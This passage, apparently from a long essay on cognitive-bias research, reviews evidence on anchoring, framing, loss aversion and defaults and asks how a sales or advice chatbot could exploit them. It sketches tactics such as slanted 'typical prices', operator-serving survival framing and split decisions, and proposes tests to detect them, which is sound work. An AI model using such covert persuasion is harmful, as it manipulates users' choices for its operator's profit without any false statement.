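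*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) tested whether anchoring gets sellers a better price. A GPT-4o seller told to anchor got higher prices from a GPT-4o buyer than one that wasn't. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was harder to anchor, and in 35 of the 50 dialogues that the researchers examined closely, it paid less than GPT-4o had. In one apartment sale, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. A seller not told to anchor got $2,150 from GPT-4o, while one told to anchor got only $1,950 from o1.

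*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) shows that a close link between the first offer and the final deal is not enough to establish anchoring. Its language models bargained over supply contracts in which the seller did not know what kind of buyer it faced. In 1,080 negotiations where the buyer made the first offer, the opening quantity correlated at 0.911 with the final quantity. But buyers who needed more opened with larger orders, so both quantities reflected the buyer's needs. When the seller went first, the correlation was only 0.164. Data on human bargaining can mislead in the same way, because the owner of a better house will usually ask for more and get more.

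The two experiments used language models on both sides, so they don't show how far a chatbot's opening offer would move a human buyer. The human negotiation studies suggest it would have some effect. The size of that effect probably depends on what the buyer knows about the market and whether they trust the chatbot's figure.

### When the number is advice

The evidence is better for people who receive a number from an AI system as advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, ran an experiment in spring 2024 with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw a portfolio that an AI system recommended, and could then revise their choice. A performance bonus gave them a reason to take the task seriously.

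The researchers randomly assigned people to see either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o. Participants knew only that the advice came from AI. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37 percent as much as the recommendations did. Eighty-one percent of participants changed their portfolios, and 95 percent of those moved toward the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. Adding a short rationale to the recommendation had no detectable effect.

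This 37 percent is calculated much like the anchoring index, which divides the difference between two groups' answers by the difference between the numbers they saw. It is also almost the same as the wheel's 0.36. But the wheel carried no information, while the AI systems had worked from the same table of returns and risks as the participants. It was reasonable for participants to give the recommendation some weight, and no single portfolio was correct.

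People who saw the aggressive portfolio still took more risk, with no detectable improvement in risk-adjusted returns. A company could therefore have changed how much risk its customers took by choosing which recommendation to show them, without telling them anything false.

It is easier to judge whether people rely on AI too much when there is a right answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Each time, the experts assessed half of the patches under time pressure.

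The AI's number had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. The researchers call this an anchoring effect. In about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing incorrect AI advice. Overall, the experts were still more accurate with the AI than without it.

Researchers often measure this influence with the weight of advice:

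weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40 percent, the AI says 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. The formula does not show whether 0.5 is too much. Suppose that the two estimates err independently and neither is consistently too high or too low. The weight that makes the average squared error smallest is then

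*w* = (own error variance) ÷ (own error variance + advice error variance).

If both sources are equally accurate, *w* is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the expert's, its error variance is a quarter as large, and *w* is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. An expert who gave such an AI a weight of 0.5 would be trusting it too little. Earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3.

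A further analysis by Rosbach and colleagues helps to separate trust from bias. The coefficient for the AI's estimate, a rough equivalent of this weight, was 0.74 when that estimate was better than the expert's own and 0.30 when it was worse. The experts could therefore partly tell good advice from bad, which a mechanical pull toward any number would not explain. They still partly followed the worse advice, which hurt their estimates.

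The argument for giving advice this much weight also assumes that the adviser is honest. A shopping assistant that earns a commission may quote a high "typical price" on purpose. A user who treats this as a neutral estimate gives it far too much weight, but their mistake is about the assistant's motives. Warning them that irrelevant numbers can sway people would not help much, because the number looks relevant, but telling them about the commission might.

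### Anchoring and the three questions

Anchoring is among the best-established effects in this field when people first explicitly compare the quantity they are estimating with the anchor. The finding that a number can sway estimates merely by being present has repeatedly failed to replicate. A catalog entry that cites the wheel-of-fortune experiment but gives a number in a restaurant's name as its example uses evidence for the first effect to support the second.

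A chatbot can easily present an anchor, since all it needs is a question and a number. It is less certain that anchors change real decisions, because most anchoring experiments asked only for estimates. Of the 21,359 participants in the Open Anchoring Quest data, only 694 could earn money for accuracy and another 432 gave prices that they would pay or accept, together about 5 percent. The experiments with real payments suggest that a number changes what people will pay when it looks informative, and has little or no effect when they can see it is random.

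The usual entry also leaves out the more promising tactic of giving slanted advice that looks neutral. A test that searches transcripts for arbitrary numbers would miss it. A developer could instead ask the chatbot for the same estimate many times, tell it in half of the runs that its operator profits from a high answer, and check whether its estimates are higher in those runs.

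## Framing: a bias, or a reasonable reading of what the speaker chose to say

If 80 percent of patients are alive five years after a treatment, a doctor can say that 80 percent survived or that 20 percent died. Researchers call the wording a frame, and a framing effect occurs when people decide differently because the frame changed. Bias catalogs list the effect because they assume that nothing relevant changed except the words. Critics reply that a speaker's choice of words is itself evidence, and that listeners are often right to use it.

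### The disease problem

In the best-known framing experiment, which Many Labs 1 later repeated, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. They told the students to treat the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. One group of 152 read descriptions of the consequences in terms of lives saved, and another of 155 read descriptions in terms of deaths.

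| Wording | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that no one dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

The two sure options describe the same outcome, and so do the two risky ones, because saving everyone means no one dies. All four options have the same expected number of survivors, since 1/3 × 600 is 200. So neither choice is an error in itself, and a person can reasonably prefer certainty when lives are at stake or prefer a chance to save everyone. The supposed error is to switch between them when the wording changes. This violates description invariance, the standard that a preference between two options should not depend on how someone describes them.

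Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 percent of people (72 minus 22) would take the sure option under one wording and gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explained it by a general tendency to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and to accept risk when outcomes look like losses.

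### Same facts or different facts

The disease problem is a case of equivalence framing, in which the speaker describes the same facts in different words. In emphasis framing, the speaker stresses different facts or considerations. A politician can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a burden on the budget. A voter who favors aid after hearing the first message but not the second is not being inconsistent, because the messages give different reasons, and people need not respond to different reasons in the same way.

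Borah (2011) counted some 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007 and found that about 60 percent used emphasis framing and about 20 percent used equivalence framing. Catalogs often illustrate "the framing effect" with the disease problem and then warn about political spin. The disease problem is poor evidence for that warning because it tests equivalence framing, while spin is usually a matter of emphasis.

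### How large the effects are

For risky choices like the disease problem, Steiger and Kühberger (2018) estimated an average *d* of 0.52 after correcting for publication bias. The earlier analysis they updated found 0.31 without correction, so the effect shows no sign of the inflation that discredited money priming. Many Labs 1 and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found similar figures. Averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the design of the task.

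Percentages show more clearly how much a persuader could gain. In more than 40 studies closely modeled on the disease problem, 63 percent of participants chose the sure option when it was described as a gain, and 41 percent when it was described as a loss. This 22-point gap is less than half the 50-point gap in the original study, but it is still large for a change of wording.

The framing effect looks smaller when measured against chance. The theory predicts that people will take the sure option in one frame and the gamble in the other. In one experiment in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, 184 of 316 participants (58 percent) chose as predicted, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The usual comparison between the two frames gave a *d* of 0.34, but measured against chance it was 0.17. None of the tests of thinking style was significantly correlated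 with following the frame, so a chatbot that profiled its users' thinking styles would probably not be able to identify whom to target.

Framing also affects moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found a *d* of 0.50 when different people saw the different frames. They also found some evidence of publication bias.

Framing's effect on behavior is less clear. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food, positive wording substantially improved attitudes (*d* = 0.82) but barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.05). In politics, *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments and similarly found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior. But a 2002 experiment by Kühberger and colleagues found the usual framing effect with both real and imaginary payoffs, as long as the sums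 weren't small.

Amsalem and Zoizner also found that framing effects were small when people saw competing frames, as they do in an election campaign. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) found that during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, voters who read a frame moved further toward the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favored. A conversation with a chatbot has no opponent, so experiments with a single frame may be the better guide to what a user thinks when the conversation ends, though they are less useful for predicting what the user thinks a week later, after hearing from the other side.

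### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

David Mandel (2014) challenged the claim that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. In ordinary speech, people often use a number to mean at least that many. Someone who says they have $20 for lunch isn't lying if they have $25. If participants take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the sure option saves 200 or more, which beats the gamble's average of 200. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure option saves 200 or fewer, and the gamble is better. Anyone who reads the numbers this way and wants as many survivors as possible should choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

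In one of Mandel's experiments, the framing effect appeared among participants who read the number as a minimum but not among those who read it as exact. That fits his account, but the participants chose their own readings, and people who read numbers as exact may differ in other ways. Adding the word "exactly" to the options, which Mandel predicted would eliminate the effect, is a better test because the experimenter controls the wording. Data Colada, a blog on which behavioral scientists check published findings, has questioned his evidence. The original problem also told participants that the estimates were exact, though they could easily have forgotten that by the time they reached the options.

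Incomplete wording may also contribute to the framing effect. The sure option says that 200 people will be saved but doesn't mention the other 400, while the risky option states both possible outcomes. When Druckman (2001) rewrote the sure option to say that 200 would be saved and 400 would die, the effect disappeared. One interpretation is that people had guessed wrongly about what would happen to the other 400. But the new sentence also contains both frames, so people no longer had a difference in wording to react to.

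A description can be complete and still keep its frame. One version can say that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved, and the other that 400 will die and 200 will not die. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) reports that the framing effect remains with such descriptions. Ambiguous or missing information probably explains part of the original effect, since changes to the wording can shrink or even reverse it, but it doesn't explain all of it.

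### What a choice of words gives away

Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information. People tend to call a cup half full when they expected it to be empty and half empty when they expected it to be full. Speakers tend to name the property that is higher than usual. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how this could explain the standard finding that people rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat." The first label suggests that the beef is leaner than usual, and the second that it is fattier than usual. A shopper who doesn't know what is typical has some reason to prefer the beef with the first label.

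Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, turned this into a general objection. They argue that a framing effect shows people are irrational only if the two frames are information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. An experimenter could meet this condition by tossing a coin to pick the wording and telling participants about the coin. Otherwise, a participant can reasonably suppose that whoever wrote the sentence had a reason for the wording.

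The argument fits beef labels and medical statistics better than it fits the disease problem. A shopper may not know how lean beef usually is, but readers of the disease problem are told to expect 600 deaths, so the choice between "saved" and "die" gives them less information.

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes errors from mistakes, which matters for any catalog of biases. A person makes an error by violating a rational norm, which can happen in a contrived experiment. An error need not lead to a mistake, which is when a person does badly in their natural environment.

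The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer extends the complaint to the whole field. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he accuses researchers of a "bias bias," a tendency to see biases where there are none. They may overlook how small samples differ from large ones, as happened in the original hot hand study. They may also mistake random error for systematic error, or an intelligent inference for a logical error, as he thinks they do with framing effects. He reviewed the literature and found little evidence that the alleged biases make people less healthy, wealthy or happy. In *The rationality wars*, a later personal reflection, he argues that many of them are useful in the real world.

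### The case for calling it a bias

Defenders of the standard view explain the effect of the beef labels differently. One explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat." According to another, query theory, a frame changes the order in which people consider the evidence, and they give more weight to what they consider first. A shopper who reads "lean" thinks of the beef's good points first and so comes up with more of them. As Leong and colleagues (2017) point out, the effect is a bias under either explanation, because neither a word's associations nor the order of someone's thoughts has anything to do with how good the beef is.

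*A meta analysis of query theory*, which covers 27 papers, found that frames change this order (*d* = 0.34) and that the change partly accounts for their effect on choices. People could still be making a reasonable inference, since a shopper who concludes from the label that the beef is unusually lean might well think of its good points first for that reason.

Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. The birds that expected seven, for whom every outcome was a disappointment, were more willing to gamble than the birds that expected one. Starlings don't interpret a speaker's choice of words, so the tendency to take risks when facing a loss can't depend entirely on language. But the birds learned what to expect from experience, so the experiment doesn't show whether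 a change of wording alone triggers the same tendency in people.

The most convincing reply is in Tversky and Kahneman's original article. They asked 150 people to make two decisions and to look at both before answering.

- Choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance to gain $1,000.
- Choose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Seventy-three percent of people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3 percent chose, gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. The popular pair is $10 worse whether the gamble succeeds or fails. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar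 pattern.

It is hard to see what inference about the speaker would make it sensible to accept $10 less in every case. Here the frame splits one problem into two, which leads people to choose a combination they reject as soon as they see the total. A chatbot could exploit the same weakness by asking a customer to decide on each part of a purchase separately. The defense is also simple, because the customer only needs to see the whole package next to the alternatives.

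The evidence suggests that some framing effects are biases and others are reasonable readings of what the speaker chose to say. Splitting a decision in two can produce a clear error. The preference for "75% lean" may well be a sound inference, and the disease problem probably lies in between.

### A treatment described by survival or by mortality

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a treatment with a five-year survival rate of 80 percent. She doesn't know the usual survival rate for her illness. The chatbot can say that 80 percent of patients survive or that 20 percent die.

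Some invented numbers show what she could reasonably conclude. Say that half of the treatments for her illness do better than the usual rate and half do worse. Honest doctors talk about survival for 80 percent of the better treatments and 40 percent of the worse ones, and otherwise they talk about deaths. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a treatment is one of the better ones, given that an honest doctor talked about survival, is

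(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 67 percent.

If the doctor talked about deaths, it is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25 percent.

A patient who reasons perfectly will therefore think better of the treatment when she hears about survival, even though the two sentences are logically equivalent. An experimenter would be wrong to count her as biased.

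Now suppose the chatbot's operator sells the treatment, and the chatbot always talks about survival. Its wording no longer helps her tell good treatments from bad ones, so she should stay at the 50 percent she started with. If she trusts it as she would an honest doctor, she will still arrive at 67 percent. Everything the chatbot told her was true, and her only mistake, like that of the shopper who trusts a slanted "typical price," is about the adviser's motives.

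This makes Gigerenzer's critique less reassuring. A way of interpreting speech can serve people well because most speakers choose their words for ordinary reasons, yet fail badly when a speaker chooses them to make a sale. If framing effects have seldom seriously harmed people so far, that is little evidence of what will happen when much of their information comes from a machine persuader. The experiments described here don't measure this either, because a chatbot didn't choose the frame in any of them.

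The right remedy depends on why the wording works. If "survive" merely sounds more pleasant than "die," the chatbot should give both the survival and death rates, as Druckman's rewritten option did. If the patient instead infers from "survive" that the rate is good, she needs the usual survival rate, because giving both figures still wouldn't show her whether 80 percent is good. If she learned that the standard treatment has a survival rate of 85 percent, she would know that this one is worse and have little reason to infer anything from the choice of word. Disclosing the operator's interest would also help in this case, but a general warning about framing effects might teach her to ignore the wording of honest doctors.

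Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that a coin toss had decided the wording. If the framing effect shrank, inference about the speaker would explain at least the part that disappeared. The rest could come from the associations of the words, or from participants not taking the coin toss into account.

Fact-checking won't catch a chatbot that frames things strategically, because all its statements can be true. The pattern shows only across many answers. A developer could ask the chatbot about treatments with the same survival rate, some sold by its operator and some by competitors, and count how often it mentions survival for the operator's treatments and deaths for the competitors'.

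## Loss aversion: a disputed quantity that rarely shows in persuasive messages

Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Most of the evidence for loss aversion comes from bets and from the prices people put on things they own. The phishing example in the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy relies on the assumption that the finding also applies to persuasive messages.

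### The value function

Prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now. A value function *v* converts an outcome *x*, measured from that point, into how much it counts in the decision:

*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) if *x* is zero or more

*v*(*x*) = −λ × *u*(−*x*) if *x* is below zero

Here *u* is a function that rises with the size of the outcome, and λ is the loss aversion coefficient. If λ is 1, losses and gains of the same size count equally. A person is loss averse if λ is above 1 and gain seeking if it is below 1.

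Only choices that mix gains and losses can reveal λ. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all of them and cancels out of the comparison. Each version of the disease problem describes only gains or only losses, so the problem can't measure λ.

In the simplest version of the theory, *u*(*x*) is just *x*. Suppose someone can take a coin flip that wins them *G* dollars or loses them $100, or can refuse and get nothing. If they give the chance of winning and the chance of losing the same weight, they are indifferent when

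½ × *G* − ½ × λ × 100 = 0, which means *G* = 100 × λ.

Three values of λ come up often in this literature. Tversky and Kahneman reported 2.25 in 1992. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found an average of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) reported 1.31.

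| Source of λ | Evidence | λ | Gain that offsets a possible loss of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | 25 graduate students | 2.25 | $225 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 articles | 1.96 | $196 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 19 estimates from 17 articles | 1.31 | $131 |

A coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 is worth $25 on average. Someone with a λ of 1.31 would take it, and someone with a λ of 1.96 would refuse.

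The 1992 figure is the median for students who made hypothetical choices, yet Brown and colleagues note that many analyses still cite it as the typical degree of loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman also used a curved function, *u*(*x*) = *x*^0.88, under which the same λ of 2.25 implies a gain of about $251. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without the model that produced it.

### Why the two averages differ

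The two meta-analyses covered different evidence. Brown and colleagues looked for every empirical paper that estimated λ, including studies of stock prices, television game shows and transportation, and used the estimates as reported. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments with bets that mixed gains and losses, and only if they could get the raw data. They then fitted a single model to all of it.

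Refitting matters because researchers can get different values of λ from the same choices. Some let the curve bend differently for gains and losses, which makes λ depend on the unit of money. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and λ is 2 when the amounts are in dollars. If the same choices are entered in cents, λ becomes 2 ÷ 100^0.1, or about 1.26. Walasek and colleagues avoided this by using the same exponent for gains and losses.

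Averaging also pushes λ upward. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, give the example of one person who counts losses double and another who counts gains double. The two are exact opposites, but their coefficients of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25 rather than 1. The estimates that Brown and colleagues collected had a mean of 1.97 but a median of 1.69.

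Both averages have limitations. The larger collection covers many more settings but includes any flaws from the original methods. The smaller one is more uniform but has only 19 estimates, of which just six showed statistically significant loss aversion. Both averages are above 1 but below the figure that made loss aversion famous.

### Stakes and the way researchers ask

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that scientists have kept believing in loss aversion despite evidence against it, and that the weight of losses relative to gains depends on context. Eldad Yechiam's review *Acceptable losses* makes a narrower claim, that people in the early studies gave extra weight to very large losses but often not to smaller ones. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, Yechiam adds that Kahneman and Tversky argued strongly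 for loss aversion in their 1979 article without reporting any experiments to support it.

In the most thorough reply, *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) analyzed data from 17,720 people. They asked 360 European car buyers about coin flips that would win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. They also used four surveys of American households, which asked about investments with an even chance of winning $20 or $100 and of losing various amounts. To estimate each person's λ, they divided the gain by the smallest loss the person refused to risk.

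The average was 1.12 for the €6 bets and between 3.3 and 3.7 in the American surveys, where the median was 2. The surveys included more than 3,000 millionaires, and only 22 percent of those asked would accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. Critics had suggested that students refuse such bets because they can't afford to lose. That doesn't explain the millionaires' refusals, since they can easily spare $50 and the bet is worth $25 on average.

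The way Mrkva and colleagues set up their questions may explain some of these results. In the surveys with $100 gains, the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100, so no loss was bigger than the gain. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that a person who answered at random would get an average λ of about 3.5, which is close to the estimates from those surveys. But the respondents weren't answering at random. If they had picked a cutoff by chance, a fifth of them would have accepted all four bets, including the one with a $100 loss, but only about 4 percent accepted that bet.

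Listing the losses from smallest to largest could also lead people to treat the questions as a multiple-choice test and accept only the best-looking bet. Refusing a bet leaves a person where they started, so a preference for leaving things alone looks the same as a dislike of losses.

Zeif and Yechiam tested these possibilities on people recruited online, using only hypothetical money. When they used the original amounts, only 22.8 percent of 400 participants accepted a coin flip to win or lose $6. They then presented the same coin flip in random order among others with losses ranging from $4 to $8. In this version, 50.7 percent of 401 participants accepted it, and the average λ was 0.92.

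Loss aversion grew with the stakes even in this balanced format. Across five studies with 2,001 people, it was absent for small amounts, very weak for average losses of $40 (λ = 1.16), and clearer at $100 (λ = 1.54). So both camps find loss aversion at $100, but they disagree about how strong it is and whether it extends to the small sums involved in most everyday purchases.

Yechiam and Zeif later reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that the reanalysis gave a λ of only 1.07 for bets with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order. Critics of loss aversion chose that subset, which excludes most of the literature, but the result agrees with their experiments.

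The format of the questions complicates measuring λ, but a persuader could use it. If changing the alternatives shown with a bet can more than double the share of people who accept it, a seller has more to gain from choosing the alternatives than from mentioning losses. A catalog that lists only loss aversion would omit this tactic.

### What the 19-country replication tested

Defenders of prospect theory can also point to *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020), in which 4,098 people in 19 countries were given 17 of the 20 problems from the 1979 article. Twelve of the original 13 comparisons between answers to pairs of problems replicated, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. Results varied more between problems than between countries.

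The replication by Ruggeri and colleagues is good evidence for several other parts of prospect theory. For example, people preferred a guaranteed gain to a larger risky one and gave too much weight to small probabilities. But loss aversion was not one of the six effects the study tested. Ruggeri and colleagues say that their replication doesn't answer all the criticisms of loss aversion, and that it can't show whether a preference for the status quo explains the evidence better. A catalog that cites the study to support its loss aversion entry is therefore citing evidence for other effects.

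### Experience and the person

Mrkva and colleagues found less loss aversion among people who knew the subject. They asked the car buyers how much they would pay for better safety, comfort, fuel economy or navigation, and how much they would want in return for giving it up. Buyers who said they knew a lot about fuel economy had a smaller gap between the two prices for that feature, but not for the others. General intelligence can't easily explain this, because it should shrink the gap for every feature.

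They favor the explanation that people often have no settled value in mind and must construct one when asked. In line with query theory, someone about to give something up thinks of its good points first. A person who already knows how much they value fuel economy has less to construct. But the buyers rated their own knowledge, and nobody assigned them to learn about cars, so the link may not be causal.

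Older people were somewhat more loss averse in all five samples, with a *d* of about 0.16 in the American ones, and more educated Americans were somewhat less loss averse. Zeif and Yechiam found neither pattern in their replication. Even if the patterns are real, they are too weak for a persuader to infer much about an individual user. As with anchoring, knowing which subjects a user is unsure about would be more useful.

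Persuaders might also test messages on language models that stand in for people, but the results could simply reflect what the models have read. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave two models, GPT-4o and Qwen, research papers that described loss aversion as a bias. The models became loss averse, and the effect size reported in a paper predicted how loss averse they became. A company that tested its sales messages this way might mistake a disputed number from the literature for a weakness in its customers.

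### One cause or four entries

Catalogs often list loss aversion next to the endowment effect, status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) and the sunk cost effect. Loss aversion offers a simple account of all three. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to someone who doesn't have it, and losses count double (λ = 2). Once they own the mug, giving it up counts as a loss of $6, so they won't sell it for less. Most changes bring some gains and some losses, so when losses weigh more, staying put will often look better. Abandoning a project means accepting the money already spent on it as a loss, so people may carry on.

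If this account is right, four entries in the catalog describe the same weakness, and a developer who tests a chatbot for every entry gives that weakness four times the weight it should have in the score.

Merging the entries is the obvious remedy, but researchers disagree about their common cause. *Thus, a loss aversion principle is rendered superfluous* (2018) quotes an abstract in which David Gal argues that a tendency to keep the status quo is enough to explain the endowment effect, status quo bias and people's reluctance to take risky bets. In each case, the choice between a gain and a loss is also a choice between changing something and doing nothing. Gal began to suspect this in 2003, when he ran a version of the standard mug experiment as a graduate student. He told Undark for *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) that owners valued their mugs more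 but didn't seem to care much about them. He wondered whether they were keeping their mugs out of inertia.

Other researchers explain the endowment effect by feelings of ownership or by a wish to avoid a bad deal. Sunk costs, which Gal's abstract doesn't mention, are a further complication, because people may carry on with a failing project simply to avoid looking wasteful.

If the different effects share a cause, the same people should tend to show them. Mrkva and colleagues let their car buyers buy or sell a model car for real money, and divided each person's selling price by their buying price. This ratio correlated at 0.55 with λ from the €6 bets, which suggests a common cause. Zeif and Yechiam found only a weak correlation, and saw an endowment effect in people who showed no loss aversion in bets. They suspect that the earlier correlation was high partly because both measures used similar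 lists of questions, so anyone looking for the best bargain would score high on both.

The evidence is too divided to justify merging the four entries. Their causes may overlap without being the same, and a persuader would use them differently. If owners keep things out of inertia, a seller should make keeping the product require no action, and warning them about losing it will add little. If they keep things because losses hurt, the warning might work. A catalog could group the entries under a note that they may share a cause and keep a separate test for each, but it shouldn't count them as four independent weaknesses.

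### Appeals to gains and appeals to losses

A chatbot can try to use loss aversion through words alone by describing what the user will lose by ignoring its advice. Researchers have tested this many times by comparing messages that recommend the same action. A gain-framed message gives the advantages of following the advice ("if you floss, your gums will stay healthy"), while a loss-framed message gives the disadvantages of not following it ("if you don't floss, you may get gum disease").

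*The Advantages of Compliance or the Disadvantages of Noncompliance?* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2006) combined 165 comparisons covering 50,780 participants and found that loss-framed appeals were not generally more persuasive than gain-framed ones. This is unexpected if losses count about twice as much as gains, because loss-framed appeals should then usually be much more persuasive.

Opposite effects in different areas might have cancelled out in the overall average. Some researchers had predicted that loss framing would work best for tests that detect disease. Taking a test risks bad news, and according to prospect theory, people accept more risk when thinking about losses. The researchers expected gain framing to work better for preventive habits, which carry little risk.

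Both predictions were right about the direction, but the differences were tiny. In *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages for encouraging disease detection* (2009), O'Keefe and Jensen combined 53 studies with 9,145 participants and found that loss-framed appeals had an advantage of 0.04 as a correlation, or a *d* of about 0.08. For prevention, gain-framed appeals had an advantage of about 0.03 as a correlation, apparently mostly from messages about dental hygiene. For vaccination, *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) found no significant difference in 32 comparisons with 11,814 participants.

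Even a *d* of 0.08 could add about three bookings per hundred people if half of them would book a test anyway. But the persuader has to know which wording works better for the subject, and always mentioning losses would have made messages about prevention slightly less persuasive.

Some researchers thought the averages were too pessimistic. *The effectiveness of gain-framed messages for encouraging disease prevention behavior* (2007), a commentary on O'Keefe and Jensen's work, argued that newer approaches to framing were promising. Others pointed out that the effect might depend on the audience, or be larger when researchers measure what people do rather than what they intend to do.

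A later review gives little support to the hope that framing would be dependable under the right conditions. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, examined 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to present one side or two. The average differences were small for these choices too. The full title adds that such choices can't be counted on, "not even when moderating conditions are specified." The weak result for loss framing is therefore not unusual, since changing the form of a message while keeping its advice seems to do little in general.

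These studies compare warnings about losses with promises of gains and find that the two persuade about equally well. Both may work, so the studies don't show that warnings about losses fail to persuade.

### Why an effect in bets can vanish in messages

A bet makes a person weigh a gain against a loss in the same decision. Each of the two flossing messages presents only one side, and the reader can work out the other. Someone who reads that flossing keeps gums healthy knows that skipping it is likely to harm their gums.

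The reference point also matters. In a bet, it is usually the money a person has before the coin lands, but readers of a health message may choose their own. Suppose a reader has healthy gums that will stay healthy if she flosses. If she doesn't floss, she will lose an amount of health worth 10 units. Her λ is 2. If her reference point is the current health of her gums, flossing has a value of 0 and not flossing has a value of −20, so flossing is better by 20.

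The loss-framed message fits that way of thinking. The gain-framed message could make flossing seem less important only if it got her to measure from diseased gums. Flossing would then be a gain of 10 and not flossing would be 0, so the difference would shrink to 10. If she measures from today's gums whichever message she reads, the difference is 20 both times, so the wording makes no difference to her even though she is as loss averse as the theory claims.

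The meta-analyses don't test this explanation, and others are possible. The losses in a message are often distant and uncertain, while those in a bet are immediate and exact. Many of the losses mentioned in messages may be too small to matter more to readers than equal gains. A warning might also annoy readers or make them defensive, which would offset any extra weight they give to the loss.

If the reference point is the main reason, a persuader gains more by changing what people have than by changing how it describes their options. By the time a free trial ends, for example, the customer is using the service and has files stored there, so canceling means giving something up, however the company words the reminder.

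## Default effects: a large effect that belongs to whoever controls the form

When a free trial turns into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels, the subscription is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. The default effect is people's tendency to end up with whichever option is the default. Words alone can't produce this effect, because someone has to control the form, the account settings or the law. Only some AI systems can therefore use it.

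### Organ donors by default

The best-known evidence concerns organ donation. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) compared estimated effective consent rates in eleven European countries. In four of them, people became donors only if they registered (opt-in), so the rate was the share who had registered. In the other seven, everyone was a donor unless they registered an objection (opt-out), so the rate was the share who had not objected.

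The opt-in rates ranged from about 4 percent in Denmark to 28 percent in the Netherlands, and the opt-out rates from 86 percent in Sweden to almost 100 percent in Austria. Asking people to register did little to close the gap. When the Netherlands created its register, it sent more than 12 million letters to a population of 15.8 million, and the effective consent rate did not change.

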